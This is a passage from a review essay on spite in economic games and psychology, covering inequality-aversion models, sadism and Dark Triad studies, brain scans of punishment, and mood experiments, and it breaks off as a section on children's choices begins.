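The weight v equals ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when she is behind, and it falls by θ if the other player has misbehaved. Without θ, this is the Fehr and Schmidt formula with ρ in place of β and σ in place of −α. However, Charness and Rabin estimate the sign of each weight from the data, so the model allows for spite.

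Someone with a ρ of 0.1 and a θ of 0.4 would never pay to harm an equal who had behaved well. If he had misbehaved, her v would fall to −0.3, and she would pay 1 to destroy 5 of his money. A researcher who left θ out of the model would mistake her for a spiteful person. But to include θ, the researcher has to decide what counts as misbehavior, and players may disagree.

### Fitting the models to choices

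People do not always make the same choice when they face the same options. Researchers therefore often use a random-utility model, in which a person is more likely to choose an option the more utility it gives her but sometimes chooses a worse one. With two options, a common form is:

probability of burning = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain/μ))

The gain is the utility from burning minus the utility from not burning, and μ measures how erratic the choices are. A selfish person who can pay 1 to destroy 5 of another player's money has a gain of −1. She will burn about 2% of the time if μ is 0.25 and 12% of the time if μ is 0.5. If 12% of players burn in a game played once, all the players may be selfish and somewhat careless, or 12% of them may be spiteful.

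Repeated choices help distinguish spite from carelessness, because a careless person burns money now and then while a spiteful one burns it nearly every time. A mixture model uses this pattern to sort people into types. The researcher chooses the number of types, and a computer finds the weight each type puts on others' losses and the share of people in each type that best fit everyone's choices. Suppose that 10% of people are spiteful and burn money 90% of the time, while the rest burn it 5% of the time. Someone who makes one choice and burns money has a two-thirds chance of being spiteful, and someone who burns it three times out of three is almost certainly spiteful.

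Mixture models can miss a rare type. If 2% of people are spiteful, a sample of 200 contains about four of them, and the model will probably assign them to a larger type that resembles them. Fitting separate weights to each person avoids this problem, but it requires many choices per person, and a few careless answers can produce a negative weight.

Kerschbamer (2015), in *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, proposed the Equality Equivalence Test, which sorts people into types without assuming a particular formula for their preferences. People choose between pairs of allocations for themselves and one other person. A spiteful person might, for example, prefer 9 for herself and 5 for the other to 10 each, and would accept 15 for the other only if she got more than 10 herself. The test assumes that how much people care about the other person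 depends only on whether that person is ahead or behind. Krawczyk and Le Lec, in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, modified the test to check this assumption and found that it generally holds.

### How many people have a negative β

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) measured α and β in the same people at Royal Holloway. They analysed 61 participants whose answers were consistent enough to give a value for each weight. They calculated α from the lowest ultimatum offer a person would accept. For β, they used a list of choices between £20 for the participant with nothing for the other person, and an equal amount for both, which rose from £0 to £20 each. Someone who first chose equality at about £15 each, for example, had a β of about 0.25.

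The last choice on the list is the best test of spite, because the person choosing received £20 whether the other person got £20 or nothing. Six of the 61, or 10%, left the other person with nothing. Blanco and colleagues noted that these six might have a negative β, but recorded it as zero.

Even 10% is probably too high. Eleven people would not give up even £1 for an equal split. When equality was free, at £20 each, five of them chose it and six did not. If all 11 had cared only about their own money and chosen at random when equality was free, the result would often have been the same.

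Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, fitted a mixture model that allowed for both reciprocity and a concern with the distribution of money. They found three types, none of them purely selfish. The least generous type put a negative weight on the other person's money when behind but was otherwise selfish. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, these people have a positive α and a β of about zero, so they are envious but not spiteful. This is good evidence that spite toward equals is uncommon, but one of the three types could still include a few spiteful people.

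### Whether the weights carry over to other games

If α and β describe a person's lasting preferences, they should predict what she does in a new game. Blanco and colleagues used β to predict three choices by the same participants. One of these choices came from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player could respond to the first player's move.

| Choice | Predicted number | Actual number | Rate among those predicted to do it | Rate among the rest |
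|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers half in the ultimatum game (β above 0.5) | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contributes nothing to the public good (β below 0.3) | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Defects on a partner who cooperated (β below 0.3) | 20 | 38 | 80% | 54% |

In the first two rows, the model gets the totals about right but is poor at predicting what each individual does. In the third, β helps predict who will defect, but far more people defected than it implies. A good fit to the totals is therefore weak evidence that a model describes the people in the sample. α and β were also unrelated to each other, and 23 of the 61 people had a β greater than their α, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

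When Blanco and colleagues fitted one pair of weights to everybody, they got an α of 0.91 and a β of 0.38, close to the averages that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. But the estimated μ was about 13. With a μ that high, a person choosing between two options would pick the one worth £1 more only 52% of the time. Some of this apparent randomness comes from treating different people as if they had the same preferences. The average β is clearly positive, but we couldn't tell from it whether six people had a negative β.

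Bruhin and colleagues found that people's types were stable over time, and that knowing a person's type substantially improved predictions of their choices in additional games. Estimating separate weights for each person added little or nothing to these predictions, probably partly because a person's estimated weights reflect mistakes as well as preferences, while mistakes tend to cancel out within a type.

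Weights estimated from one game can also fail to predict choices in another because the other player is responsible for the outcome in only one of them. From rejected ultimatum offers, Fehr and Schmidt inferred that 70% of people had an α of at least 0.5. Anyone with an α above 1/3 should give up 200 to destroy another player's 800, yet none of Charness and Rabin's students did this to a player who had done nothing.

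Fehr and Schmidt partly anticipated this problem. They say α can stand for anger at bad intentions as well as a dislike of being behind, and that Blount's results imply a lower α when a random device makes the offer. This makes the model more flexible, but it also means a researcher cannot use an α estimated from the ultimatum game to predict how people will treat an innocent stranger.

### Leaving out what players expect

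Players' expectations are a further source of error. Expecting harm can change whether burning is worthwhile in the Fehr and Schmidt model, but not in a model with a constant w. Suppose two players have 10 each, each can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's money, and one player is sure that her partner will burn. If she does nothing, she will end with 5 and he with 9. If she burns too, both will end with 4. In the Fehr and Schmidt model, she will burn if her α is above 0.25, even if she dislikes being ahead.

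She does not need to be sure that her partner will burn money. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.25, both ordinary values in Fehr and Schmidt's view, she will burn if she puts the chance above 40%. A researcher who assumed that she expected no harm would conclude that her β was below −0.25 and call her spiteful.

The mistake could be very large in Abbink and de Haan's first-strike game. If a model ignored the threat of being attacked, its estimates would imply that the population was full of malicious people when both players could attack and had none when only one could.

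Asking people what they expect others to do would help, but spiteful players may expect spite from others. Blanco and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ultimatum game, where people who demanded more as responders also offered more as proposers. This makes sense if they assumed others were equally demanding. One-sided games avoid this problem.

### One number for fifteen societies

Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009), in *Homo Æqualis*, asked how much of the variation in the second round of fieldwork by Henrich and colleagues a single number could explain. Their model has one weight, A, for the dislike of inequality. With two players and a stake of 1, it is:

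utility = own money − (A/4) × (difference between the two payoffs)²

In the dictator game, a person with an A of at least 1 should give away 1/2 − 1/(2A) of the money. If the average gift in a society is 35%, A is about 3.3, and responders there should reject ultimatum offers below about 23%.

The model predicts offers well. Societies that gave more as dictators also offered more in the ultimatum game, almost one for one. People who had given 10% or less as dictators raised their offers by an average of 23 percentage points when the other player could reject, as the model predicts. It can also explain some refusals of over-generous offers, since a person with an A above 4 would turn down an offer of the whole sum. Such refusals were more common in societies with larger dictator gifts.

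It is much worse at predicting which low offers people will reject. The Yasawa and the Maragoli both gave an average of 35% as dictators, but the lowest offer they would accept averaged 6% among the Yasawa and 30% among the Maragoli. Barr and colleagues could statistically reject the predicted relationship for only three societies, and the Yasawa were not among them. Their test looks too lenient, because the answers of the 34 Yasawan responders had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so their average should be accurate to within about 5 points, and that margin falls far short of 23%.

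The Gusii were one of the three exceptions. They gave 33% as dictators but demanded 38% as responders. Barr and colleagues suggest that the Gusii have a taste for vengeance and that most of the other societies have an aversion to it. This is possible, but they had separate evidence of such an aversion only for the Yasawa, and an extra motive that can either raise or lower the prediction will fit almost any result.

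Barr and colleagues do not allow A to be negative, so their model cannot represent spite. Rejecting a low offer out of malice will look like a strong dislike of inequality. The model also assumes that players know one another's preferences, so nobody should make an offer that leads to a fine in the third-party game. But when Barr and colleagues matched every first player with every possible punisher from the same society, 30% of the pairs ended in a fine. They think a model in which players are uncertain about one another's preferences might do better.

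Some of the most extreme responders do not fit any of these models. Six Sursurunga and three Hadza would accept only offers of more than half. These nine probably make up most of the 11 responders from the same fieldwork who had seemed to have a strong, constant wish to harm. Four of the Sursurunga insisted on the entire stake and said afterwards that they had wanted "all or nothing". Their community knew these four as difficult people who might retaliate with sorcery if crossed.

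Barr and colleagues suggest that players who turned down 90% of the money were maintaining a reputation as ruthless bargainers. The game was anonymous, but players could tell their neighbors what they had done. This explanation is more believable than spite, which would have to be extreme to make someone refuse that much.

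## Sadism and other personality traits behind destructive choices

The Sursurunga players who insisted on the whole stake were already known in their community as difficult people. If a few people like them cause most destruction, researchers should be able to identify them with a personality questionnaire, but questionnaires should be of little help if destruction depends mainly on the situation.

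In Kimbrough and Reiss's experiment, most participants were either spiteful throughout the session or not spiteful at all. *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014) puts the proportion who were consistently spiteful at roughly 25%. But harming others cost these participants nothing, and a single session cannot show how they would behave a month later.

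### Measuring dark traits

Psychologists who study harmful behavior often measure three traits known as the Dark Triad. Narcissism is self-importance and a sense of entitlement, Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate people, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness. Some add a fourth, everyday sadism, which is a tendency in ordinary people to enjoy hurting others.

Sadists enjoy harming others and may give up nothing to do it. Spite means accepting a loss to harm someone, whether or not one enjoys the result. Marcus and colleagues therefore wrote a separate Spitefulness Scale, in which every item involves at least a small loss to the respondent. They tested it on 946 American students and 297 other adults.

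The sadism item below comes from *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013), and the others come from Marcus and colleagues. Reliability here means how well the answers to a scale's items agree with one another, with a maximum of 1.

| Trait | Sample item | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism (leadership items) | "If I ruled the world, it would be a much better place" | 0.66 |
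| Machiavellianism | Tell people what they want to hear | 0.75 |
| Psychopathy (callous, selfish side) | "For me, what's right is whatever I can get away with" | 0.75 |
| Sadism | "Hurting people is exciting" | 0.87 |
| Spitefulness | Would take a punch if a disliked person got two | 0.94 |

Someone who would take one punch so that another person gets two has a w below −0.5, at least for punches. But in this item and five others of the 17, the other person is someone the respondent dislikes. Two items concern people who deserve punishment, four people who have complained or seem impatient, two officials whose election the respondent opposed, and two students who get more extra credit. The only item that comes close to harming a stranger who has done nothing wrong is about leaving a parking space slowly when another driver is waiting. A high score may therefore reflect grudges, irritability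 or envy more than a constant negative w.

Spitefulness was closely related to callousness, with a correlation of 0.65 among the students and 0.71 among the other adults. It was more weakly related to an erratic, thrill-seeking way of life (0.22 and 0.43), so people who call themselves spiteful seem to be more cold than impulsive. Men scored somewhat higher on spitefulness than women, and younger adults scored higher than older ones. All these traits were self-reported, and people willing to admit to one unpleasant trait may be more willing to admit to others, which would raise the correlations.

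### Grinding bugs and blasting noise

Buckels and colleagues tested whether people who score high on sadism also behave cruelly. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and let each choose one of four tasks. Nineteen students (26.8%) chose to kill bugs, 19 to help the experimenter kill them, 24 to clean dirty toilets, and nine to endure the pain of ice water.

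Participants who chose to kill bugs received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labeled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the bugs into the grinder and force down the lid, which produced a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

An increase of one standard deviation in sadism roughly doubled the odds of choosing a crueler task, with gender, fear of bugs and the Dark Triad held constant. This result is fragile, because it was not significant (p = 0.10) without the adjustments for gender and fear of bugs. The choice was also not spiteful, since the students gave up nothing by killing bugs and avoided the toilets and the ice water.

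Among students with high sadism scores, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who had chosen to clean toilets or endure ice water. However, the experimenters had excused the second group from their tasks, so only the bug killers had done what they chose.

The second study came much closer to spite. Another 71 students each played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. Before each of eight trials, both sides chose how loud a blast of noise the other would hear if the other lost. The opponent always chose zero, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some students could deliver their blasts without doing any work. The others first had to count how often a letter appeared in paragraphs of nonsense text. This was dull, and they could skip it by sparing the opponent.

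The table gives each trait's correlation, adjusted for gender, with the strength of the free blasts and with how often students worked to deliver a blast.

| Trait | Free blasts | Working for a blast |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The data from Buckels and colleagues do not firmly support their conclusion that, of the people with dark traits, only sadists would work to hurt an innocent person. When they analyzed all four traits together, the effect of sadism on working was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Their reported degrees of freedom also imply that this analysis included only 27 of the 39 students in the work condition. With 27 people, the true correlation between sadism and working could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and the difference between the correlations for sadism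 (0.40) and psychopathy (0.22) could easily be due to chance.

The problem is worse because many people who score high on sadism also score high on psychopathy. An analysis that holds psychopathy constant therefore has to rely on the few who score high on only one of the two traits.

In the same study, when blasts were free, students with higher sadism scores tended to increase the volume once they had seen that the opponent would not attack. Fear and revenge cannot explain this behavior, and most players in destruction games do the opposite, sparing a partner they know to be peaceful. However, only 32 students took part in this condition.

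PsyPost reports that Jill Lobbestael and colleagues later gave both the bug-grinding and noise-blast tasks to 120 people in Maastricht, with an actor in a recorded video as the victim of the noise. The results only partly agree with the earlier ones. Narcissistic people delivered fewer blasts, whereas in the study by Buckels and colleagues they had delivered stronger ones. Psychopathy did not strongly predict blasting. People who scored high on coldheartedness, a lack of emotional concern for others, enjoyed grinding bugs more but did not grind more of them.

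Only 11% of the participants felt more pleasure after grinding bugs, and 20% after blasting noise. Most of the harm in such tasks may therefore come from people who do not enjoy it and are only doing what the experimenter has set up. But these shares are well above the 2 to 4% who harmed a peaceful stranger in the strictest destruction games. Some people may enjoy being cruel when given the opportunity, but not seek it out or pay for it.

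*Behavioral Evidence of Everyday Sadism* (Córdova et al., 2018) found that sadistic people liked cruel games and videos more. The relationship was significant for enjoying verbal cruelty and for enjoying cruelty as a spectator. Watching such a video hurts nobody, so this is even weaker evidence about who would pay to harm someone.

### Boredom

People may also do cruel things because they are bored. Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues tested this in nine studies, reported in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*. In one study, according to The Psychologist, 129 people handed in their phones and sat in a cubicle with three named maggots and a coffee grinder. Some watched a 20-minute film of a waterfall, and others watched a documentary about the Alps. As in the earlier experiment, the grinder did not harm the maggots. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the people who watched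 the duller waterfall film did most of the grinding.

In two online experiments where participants could add to or deduct from another participant's money, those who felt more bored were more likely to deduct. Boredom also led to more cruelty among people with low sadism scores when they had no alternative. The researchers attributed the effect to a search for excitement and novelty. This motive corresponds more to *a* in Jeon and Mago's formula, the satisfaction of acting at all, than to *h*, the satisfaction that grows with the damage. Dull laboratory tasks may therefore cause some destruction by themselves.

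### Traits in games for money

Tests of personality in paid destruction games have had "decidedly mixed" results, according to Jeon and Mago. They report that in *Destructor Game* (Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse, 2012), the one-sided experiment in which 15.5% of players destroyed money, people more open to new experiences destroyed more, while more neurotic or more extraverted people destroyed less.

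This does not match the questionnaire results. People who scored high on the Spitefulness Scale were slightly less open to experience on one personality test and clearly less open on another (−0.10 and −0.35). The mismatch may arise because some people who made destructive choices were merely curious and had no reason to call themselves spiteful.

Scores on the Spitefulness Scale have been more closely linked to destructive choices. In a British sample of 113 people, those with higher scores were more likely to pay to destroy someone else's money, and among those who paid, higher scorers spent more. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the game, so having just destroyed a stranger's money may have led them to describe themselves as more spiteful.

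In 2017, Nichola Raihani and Paul Deutchman compared people in India and the United States. Jeon and Mago report that the study found people with stronger Dark Triad traits destroyed more, especially in competitive settings. The Indian participants had higher trait scores and were also more antisocial. With only two countries, we can't tell whether personality explains the difference in behavior, because the two samples may also have differed in income, what they expected from strangers or how readily they agreed with questionnaire items.

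Traits may depend partly on living conditions. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* describes a study of nearly 2 million people in 183 countries. The study measured what dark traits have in common and found moderately higher levels in societies that had more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about 20 years earlier. A lasting trait and a harsh environment may therefore both help explain the same destructive choice.

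Sadism might also explain why some people punish cooperators. In an experiment at the University of Ulm, 99 students played six rounds of a public goods game with punishment, in groups that changed every round. Before playing, about half answered questions about their own death and the rest about a visit to the dentist. The researchers thought a reminder of death would threaten students' self-esteem, and that sadistic students would restore theirs by dominating others.

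Thinking about death led to more punishment of cooperators among students with relatively high sadism scores, but not among those with low scores. Sadism did not predict punishment of free riders. This is some evidence that the two kinds of punishment have different motives, since a person who enjoys hurting people might punish anyone. But the effect depended on combining high sadism scores with thoughts of death, and 99 people are too few to establish such an interaction reliably. The high scorers were also not very sadistic. The average answer to the sadism items was 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers' example of a high scorer, one standard deviation above the average, was at 2.86, which still means mostly disagreeing with statements like "I enjoy hurting people."

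*Sadism, the Intuitive System, and Antisocial Punishment in the Public Goods Game* describes two further studies of whether sadists punish cooperators on impulse. The idea fits results from Nanjing, where students punished cooperators more often while trying to remember a long number, although nobody measured the students' sadism.

Small samples are an even bigger problem in destruction games because so few people destroy anything. In *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, only 18 of 172 participants (10.5%) did. Their personalities would have to differ greatly from those of the other participants for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

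The rarity of destruction also limits how large a correlation can be. Suppose that 10% of people destroy money, and we divide everyone into a more sadistic half and a less sadistic half. If all the destroyers were in the more sadistic half, the correlation between being in that half and destroying money would be only 0.33. If 16% of the more sadistic half and 4% of the less sadistic half destroyed money, the correlation would be 0.2. So a correlation that looks weak can mean that one group destroys money four times as often as the other. But 84% of the more sadistic half would still leave the money alone, so a high sadism score would poorly predict what any one person will do.

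### People who both give and destroy

Several experiments have found people who both give and destroy. If a few hostile people did most of the destroying, we would expect them to be ungenerous too. Jeon and Mago discuss the idea that people who do both want to influence what happens to others, for better or worse, so they give or destroy depending on which the game allows.

One of Jeon and Mago's examples is weaker than it seems. They report that 16% of the Namibian herders who destroyed money, about 6 of 38, had also contributed more than the median to the public good. Up to half of all the herders could have been above the median, so by this figure the destroyers were probably less generous than the others.

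Punishment in the Ulm experiment is a better example. Students who spent more on punishing cooperators also tended to spend more on punishing free riders (the correlation was 0.31). We would expect this from people who like to use whatever power they have, but also from people with a constant negative w.

Letting people choose between helping and harming can separate these two explanations, because someone who only wants to have an effect can choose to help. When Bauer and colleagues offered both options, people who decided alone were much more likely to pay to help a stranger than to harm one. Some of the people who destroy money when they can do nothing else might have helped if they had been given that choice. A wish for influence cannot explain why a few people still chose harm, since they could have had the same influence by giving.

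## Anger and brain activity when people punish

Few people score high on sadism, but almost anyone might enjoy getting back at a person who has cheated them. Players may therefore pay to punish because it feels good in itself. Researchers have tested this idea by scanning people's brains as they decide whether to punish, and by measuring or changing their emotions. It matters for spite whose loss people enjoy, because someone with a constant negative w should enjoy anyone's loss, while an avenger should enjoy only an offender's.

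### Betrayed players in a scanner

In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 men while they played a trust game with anonymous partners. Each player started with 10 units of money. If the man in the scanner sent his 10 to his partner, the experimenters quadrupled it, so the partner had 50 and the man had nothing. The partner could then return 25 or keep everything.

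Each man met seven partners, and four of them ended up with all the money. After each betrayal, both players received another 20 units, and the man had one minute to decide whether to give his partner up to 20 punishment points. During that minute, the researchers measured blood flow in his brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer. They analyzed the 14 men who had trusted their partners. The four betrayals differed as follows:

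| Who decided to keep the money | Cost of a point to the punisher | Cost to the partner | Men who punished | Activity in the caudate nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | 1 | 2 | 12 of 14 | Above average |
| The partner | 0 | 2 | 14 of 14 | Above average |
| The partner | 0 | 0 | Symbolic only | Below average |
| A random device | 1 | 2 | 3 of 14 | Below average |

Comparing the first and last rows is a good test of spite. Harming the partner cost the same in both, and the partner was equally far ahead, so neither a constant negative w nor envy can explain why 12 men punished in one case and three in the other. Those three punished only a little. As in Blount's ultimatum games, people reacted to who was responsible.

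The caudate nucleus is part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps people and animals learn which actions bring rewards. The caudate was more active when the men wanted to punish and could do real damage than when either condition was missing. Men with more caudate activity also spent more on punishment.

The correlation between caudate activity and punishment does not by itself show which led to the other. De Quervain and colleagues therefore looked at the 11 men who gave the maximum punishment when it was free. All of them did the same damage, but those with more caudate activity in that round spent more on punishment when it cost them money. The researchers concluded that the activity reflected the satisfaction each man expected from punishing.

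The test is clever, but 11 men is a very small sample. The size of the correlation is also uncertain. The researchers measured it at slightly different points in the caudate from those in their main result, which suggests that they looked for the points where the link was strongest. A scan covers thousands of points, and some will match people's behavior closely by chance.

### Why striatal activity does not prove pleasure

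Money and other rewards activate the striatum, and so does punishing a cheat. This is evidence that people enjoy punishing, but not proof, because the striatum is active in other circumstances too. Suppose that it responds to 80% of the tasks people enjoy and 40% of those they don't. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that people enjoy punishing, seeing the activity would raise it to 67%.

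The striatum also responds to surprising or attention-grabbing events, and to the effort an action requires. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, a review of research on revenge, says that activity in reward areas does not in itself imply pleasure, and that it is linked more generally to reinforcing some behaviors over others. The response to money also depends on the context. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* includes a meta-analysis of 25 studies, which found that the striatum responds more strongly to rewards in tasks where people can also lose. The strength of the response is therefore a poor measure of how much someone enjoys something.

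In another experiment, bystanders could either help the victim of an unfair division or punish the offender. *Helping or punishing strangers* reports that both choices activated the striatum, with no significant difference between them. The bystanders may have enjoyed both, or the activity may reflect something else both choices had in common, such as taking an action that mattered. Either way, the activity does not show a specific taste for hurting people. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2009) write in *The pains and pleasures of social life* that cooperating, being treated fairly and giving to charity also activate the brain's reward network.

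Wanting to punish is also different from enjoying it. De Quervain and colleagues note that cocaine and nicotine activate the caudate, but smokers can crave a cigarette that gives them little pleasure. The scan covered the minute before each man submitted his decision, so at best it shows what he expected to feel. In the questionnaires, the men rated how unfair the partner had been and how much they wanted to punish him, which doesn't tell us how they felt after punishing. Their expectations could easily be wrong. In the Maastricht experiment with bugs and noise blasts, only a minority felt more pleasure after doing harm.

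Even if punishing made the men feel better, they may only have felt relieved. De Quervain and colleagues acknowledge that a man might feel bad about letting a cheat go unpunished, and punish to avoid that feeling. Someone who punishes for relief needs an offense to be upset about, unlike someone who enjoys other people's losses.

Some evidence goes beyond correlation. The review *Neural components of altruistic punishment* describes an experiment in which reducing people's serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, made them more likely to punish unfair offers and changed activity in the striatum. This suggests that the striatum plays some part in the decision to punish. But serotonin affects much of the brain, so the treatment might have made people more irritable without making revenge more satisfying.

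### The reaction to an unfair offer

Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, studied brain activity just before responders rejected an offer. Before the scan, 19 responders met ten people and were told they would play once with each, but the researchers had fixed all the offers in advance. Half were even splits of $10, and the rest gave the responder $1, $2 or $3. Responders also received the same offers from a computer.

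Low offers from people activated the anterior insula, a region involved in pain, disgust and other unpleasant states. It was more active for offers of $1 than of $2, and more active for low offers from a person than for the same offers from a computer. Responders with more activity there rejected more of the low offers. Low offers also activated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a goal in mind, but activity there alone did not predict who would reject them.

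Sanfey and colleagues suggest that people feel torn between resentment of unfairness and the goal of making money. That is plausible, and players often say they were angry when they turned down a low offer. But the insula also responds to hunger and thirst, so researchers can't identify anger specifically from a scan. The links between insula activity and rejection were also weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10.

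*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* reports that people who reject unfair offers and also punish on behalf of strangers are generous in other games, while people who only reject unfair offers made to themselves are selfish. Both groups may be angry when they reject an offer, so signs of anger during a brain scan would not show which group a person belongs to.

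### Watching someone else suffer

People can enjoy another person's misfortune without causing it. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006) had 16 men and 16 women play a trust game with two actors, one who returned generous amounts and one who returned very little. The participants then lay in a scanner and saw signals showing when each actor was about to receive a painful electric shock.

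When the fair actor was in pain, both men and women had more activity in brain regions that also respond to one's own pain. Women's response to the unfair actor's pain was only slightly weaker, but men showed no increase in these regions. Men also had more activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in predicting rewards, when the unfair actor was in pain than when the fair one was. The difference was larger in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge.

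The results fit models such as Levine's, in which the weight on another person's payoff depends on how that person behaves. Someone who wished everyone ill should have welcomed the fair actor's pain as well. But the striatum result comes from comparing responses to the two actors, so it could partly reflect an unpleasant reaction to the fair one's pain. Singer and colleagues also used a lenient statistical threshold and warned that punishment by physical pain might have favored a response in men. Participants did not pay for the shocks or decide whether to give them.

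Takahashi and colleagues (2009), in *When your gain is my pain and your pain is my gain*, studied envy of people who had done nothing wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, 19 volunteers read about a main character, a student they were asked to identify with, and three other students. Volunteers felt most envious of a student who was superior in ways that mattered to the main character, and their anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked to distress and conflict, was more active. They reported more pleasure and had more activity in the striatum when misfortune struck the envied student. People whose cingulate had responded more strongly to the envied student also had a stronger striatal response to that student's misfortune.

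The science journalist Sharon Begley, in *Your brain on schadenfreude or not*, asked whether this study had made a statistical error described by Ed Vul and colleagues. They had criticized brain researchers for searching a scan for the points that best matched a measure of personality or emotion and then reporting the strength of the match at those same points, which exaggerates the link. The criticism applies mainly to correlations across people, and less to the finding that the volunteers reported more pleasure.

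*The envious brain* used a game of chance played for money. Players who had lost still reported joy if the other player had lost more, and players who had won felt envious if the other had won more. Activity in the ventral striatum followed a similar pattern. A wish to come out ahead can explain the joy, but revenge cannot, because the other player had not treated them badly.

Smiles are a more direct sign of pleasure than blood flow in the striatum. PsyPost's *Schadenfreude feeling pleasure over the misfortune of those you envy is biological* describes research by Susan Fiske and a colleague in which people smiled more at bad events than at good ones, but only when the events happened to members of groups they envied. This is good evidence that people can enjoy an innocent person's bad luck, but not that they would pay to cause it. Such envy should also disappear when the other person has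 no advantage.

### Pooling the scans

Most of these studies scanned fewer than 35 people, so pooled results are a useful check. Zinchenko (2019), in *Brain responses to social punishment*, combined 17 articles with 383 participants and expected activity in the ventral striatum, but instead found activity that was consistent across studies in parts of the frontal cortex and the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells next to the insula. The analysis left out PET studies, including the one by de Quervain and colleagues.

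Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues (2021) combined 43 studies of punishment, with 1,351 participants in total, in *A meta‐analysis on shared and distinct neural correlates*. They found consistent activity in the insula and several frontal regions but did not list the striatum.

These results weaken the claim that punishing is rewarding, but they don't refute it. Boccadoro and colleagues' analysis of ultimatum games included 22 comparisons of unfair with fair offers, but only nine of rejecting with accepting. The pooled scans therefore show mostly how people react to an unfair offer, not what they feel when they punish someone for making one. When *Group Membership Modulates the Neural Circuitry Underlying Third Party Punishment* compared bystanders' decisions to punish unfairness with decisions not to, it did find activity in the ventral tegmental area, which supplies the striatum with dopamine.

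Boccadoro and colleagues also use "spite" more loosely than economists do. They describe the punishment in 19 of their studies as driven by "anger or spite", but the participants had been provoked, and in the typical task they could hurt their opponent without giving anything up. Such studies are evidence about retaliation, but not about people who would pay to harm someone who had left them alone.

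### Changing people's moods

Questionnaires link anger to destruction more directly than scans do. In the power-to-take game, one player announces what share of another's income she will take, and he can destroy some or all of it before she does. If she plans to take 6 out of 10, destroying everything costs him 4 and her 6, which would require a w below −2/3. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* reports that most studies of this game identify anger, irritation and contempt as the main reasons for destruction. But both the anger and the destruction may result from the size of the demand. To test whether anger itself makes people destructive, experimenters have to change people's emotions independently of the other player's behavior.

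Lisette Ibanez and Hayet Saadaoui ran an experiment in Montpellier in which 172 participants first watched a slideshow of 15 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. The participants could then pay 10 to destroy 50 of a partner's 100, and 18 of them did.

| Pictures | Change in happiness (scale of 0 to 99) | Destroyed money |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +3 | 5 of 60 |
| Neutral | −6 | 7 of 57 |
| Unpleasant | −25 | 6 of 55 |

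The unpleasant pictures clearly lowered people's mood but did not make them more destructive. However, the mood scale ran from sad to happy, so the experiment did not test anger. The groups were also so small that destruction would have had to rise from 12% to about a third for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

Mood did affect what participants expected. Those who had seen pleasant pictures thought about 20% of other people would destroy money, compared with 27% after neutral pictures. Participants who expected more destruction were also more likely to destroy money themselves. A better mood might therefore reduce destruction by making people less suspicious, even if it doesn't change how much they enjoy doing harm.

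The same explanation could apply to Blackwell and Diamond's (2017) experiment on hugging. Jeon and Mago report that 22% of participants destroyed money when nobody hugged, but none did when they hugged before the game. A hug may make people feel warmer toward others, but it may also reassure them that nobody means them harm, or lead them to guess how the experimenters hope they will behave. Physical discomfort seems to have the opposite effect, since Almås and colleagues (2025) found more destruction in extreme heat.

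Zeitzoff's experiment in Israel tested the effect of anger directly, but only toward a partner who had just punished the participant. According to Jeon and Mago, making people angry increased destruction in Ofakim, which had seen less rocket fire, but reduced it in Sderot, which had seen more. So anger does not always make people more vengeful. People in Sderot may have learned to control their anger, but the two cities could differ in many other ways.

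Unprovoked harm is difficult to study in a scanner because it is rare. Bauer and colleagues found that 4% of students who decided alone would pay to harm a peaceful stranger. At that rate, a study of 100 volunteers would include only about four such people. Researchers could get more destruction by making it free, but some of the destroyers might then be bored or curious, and researchers would learn little from their scans about whether people enjoy causing harm.

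## Spite in children and other primates

Adults know that harming a peaceful stranger looks bad, which may be one reason so few do it in experiments. Young children and animals probably worry less about appearances, but they can't follow a page of instructions about tokens and prices. Researchers therefore usually let them choose between portions of food they can see.

### Choosing between sweets

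Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, tested 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8. Each child chose between two pieces of cardboard showing different ways to divide sweets between the child and somebody in a group photograph. Arrows on the cardboard pointed from one portion to the child and from the other to the photograph. The researchers told the children that no parent, teacher or other child would find out what they had chosen.

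Every child faced three choices, given here with the child's own sweets first:

- 1 and 1, or 1 and 0
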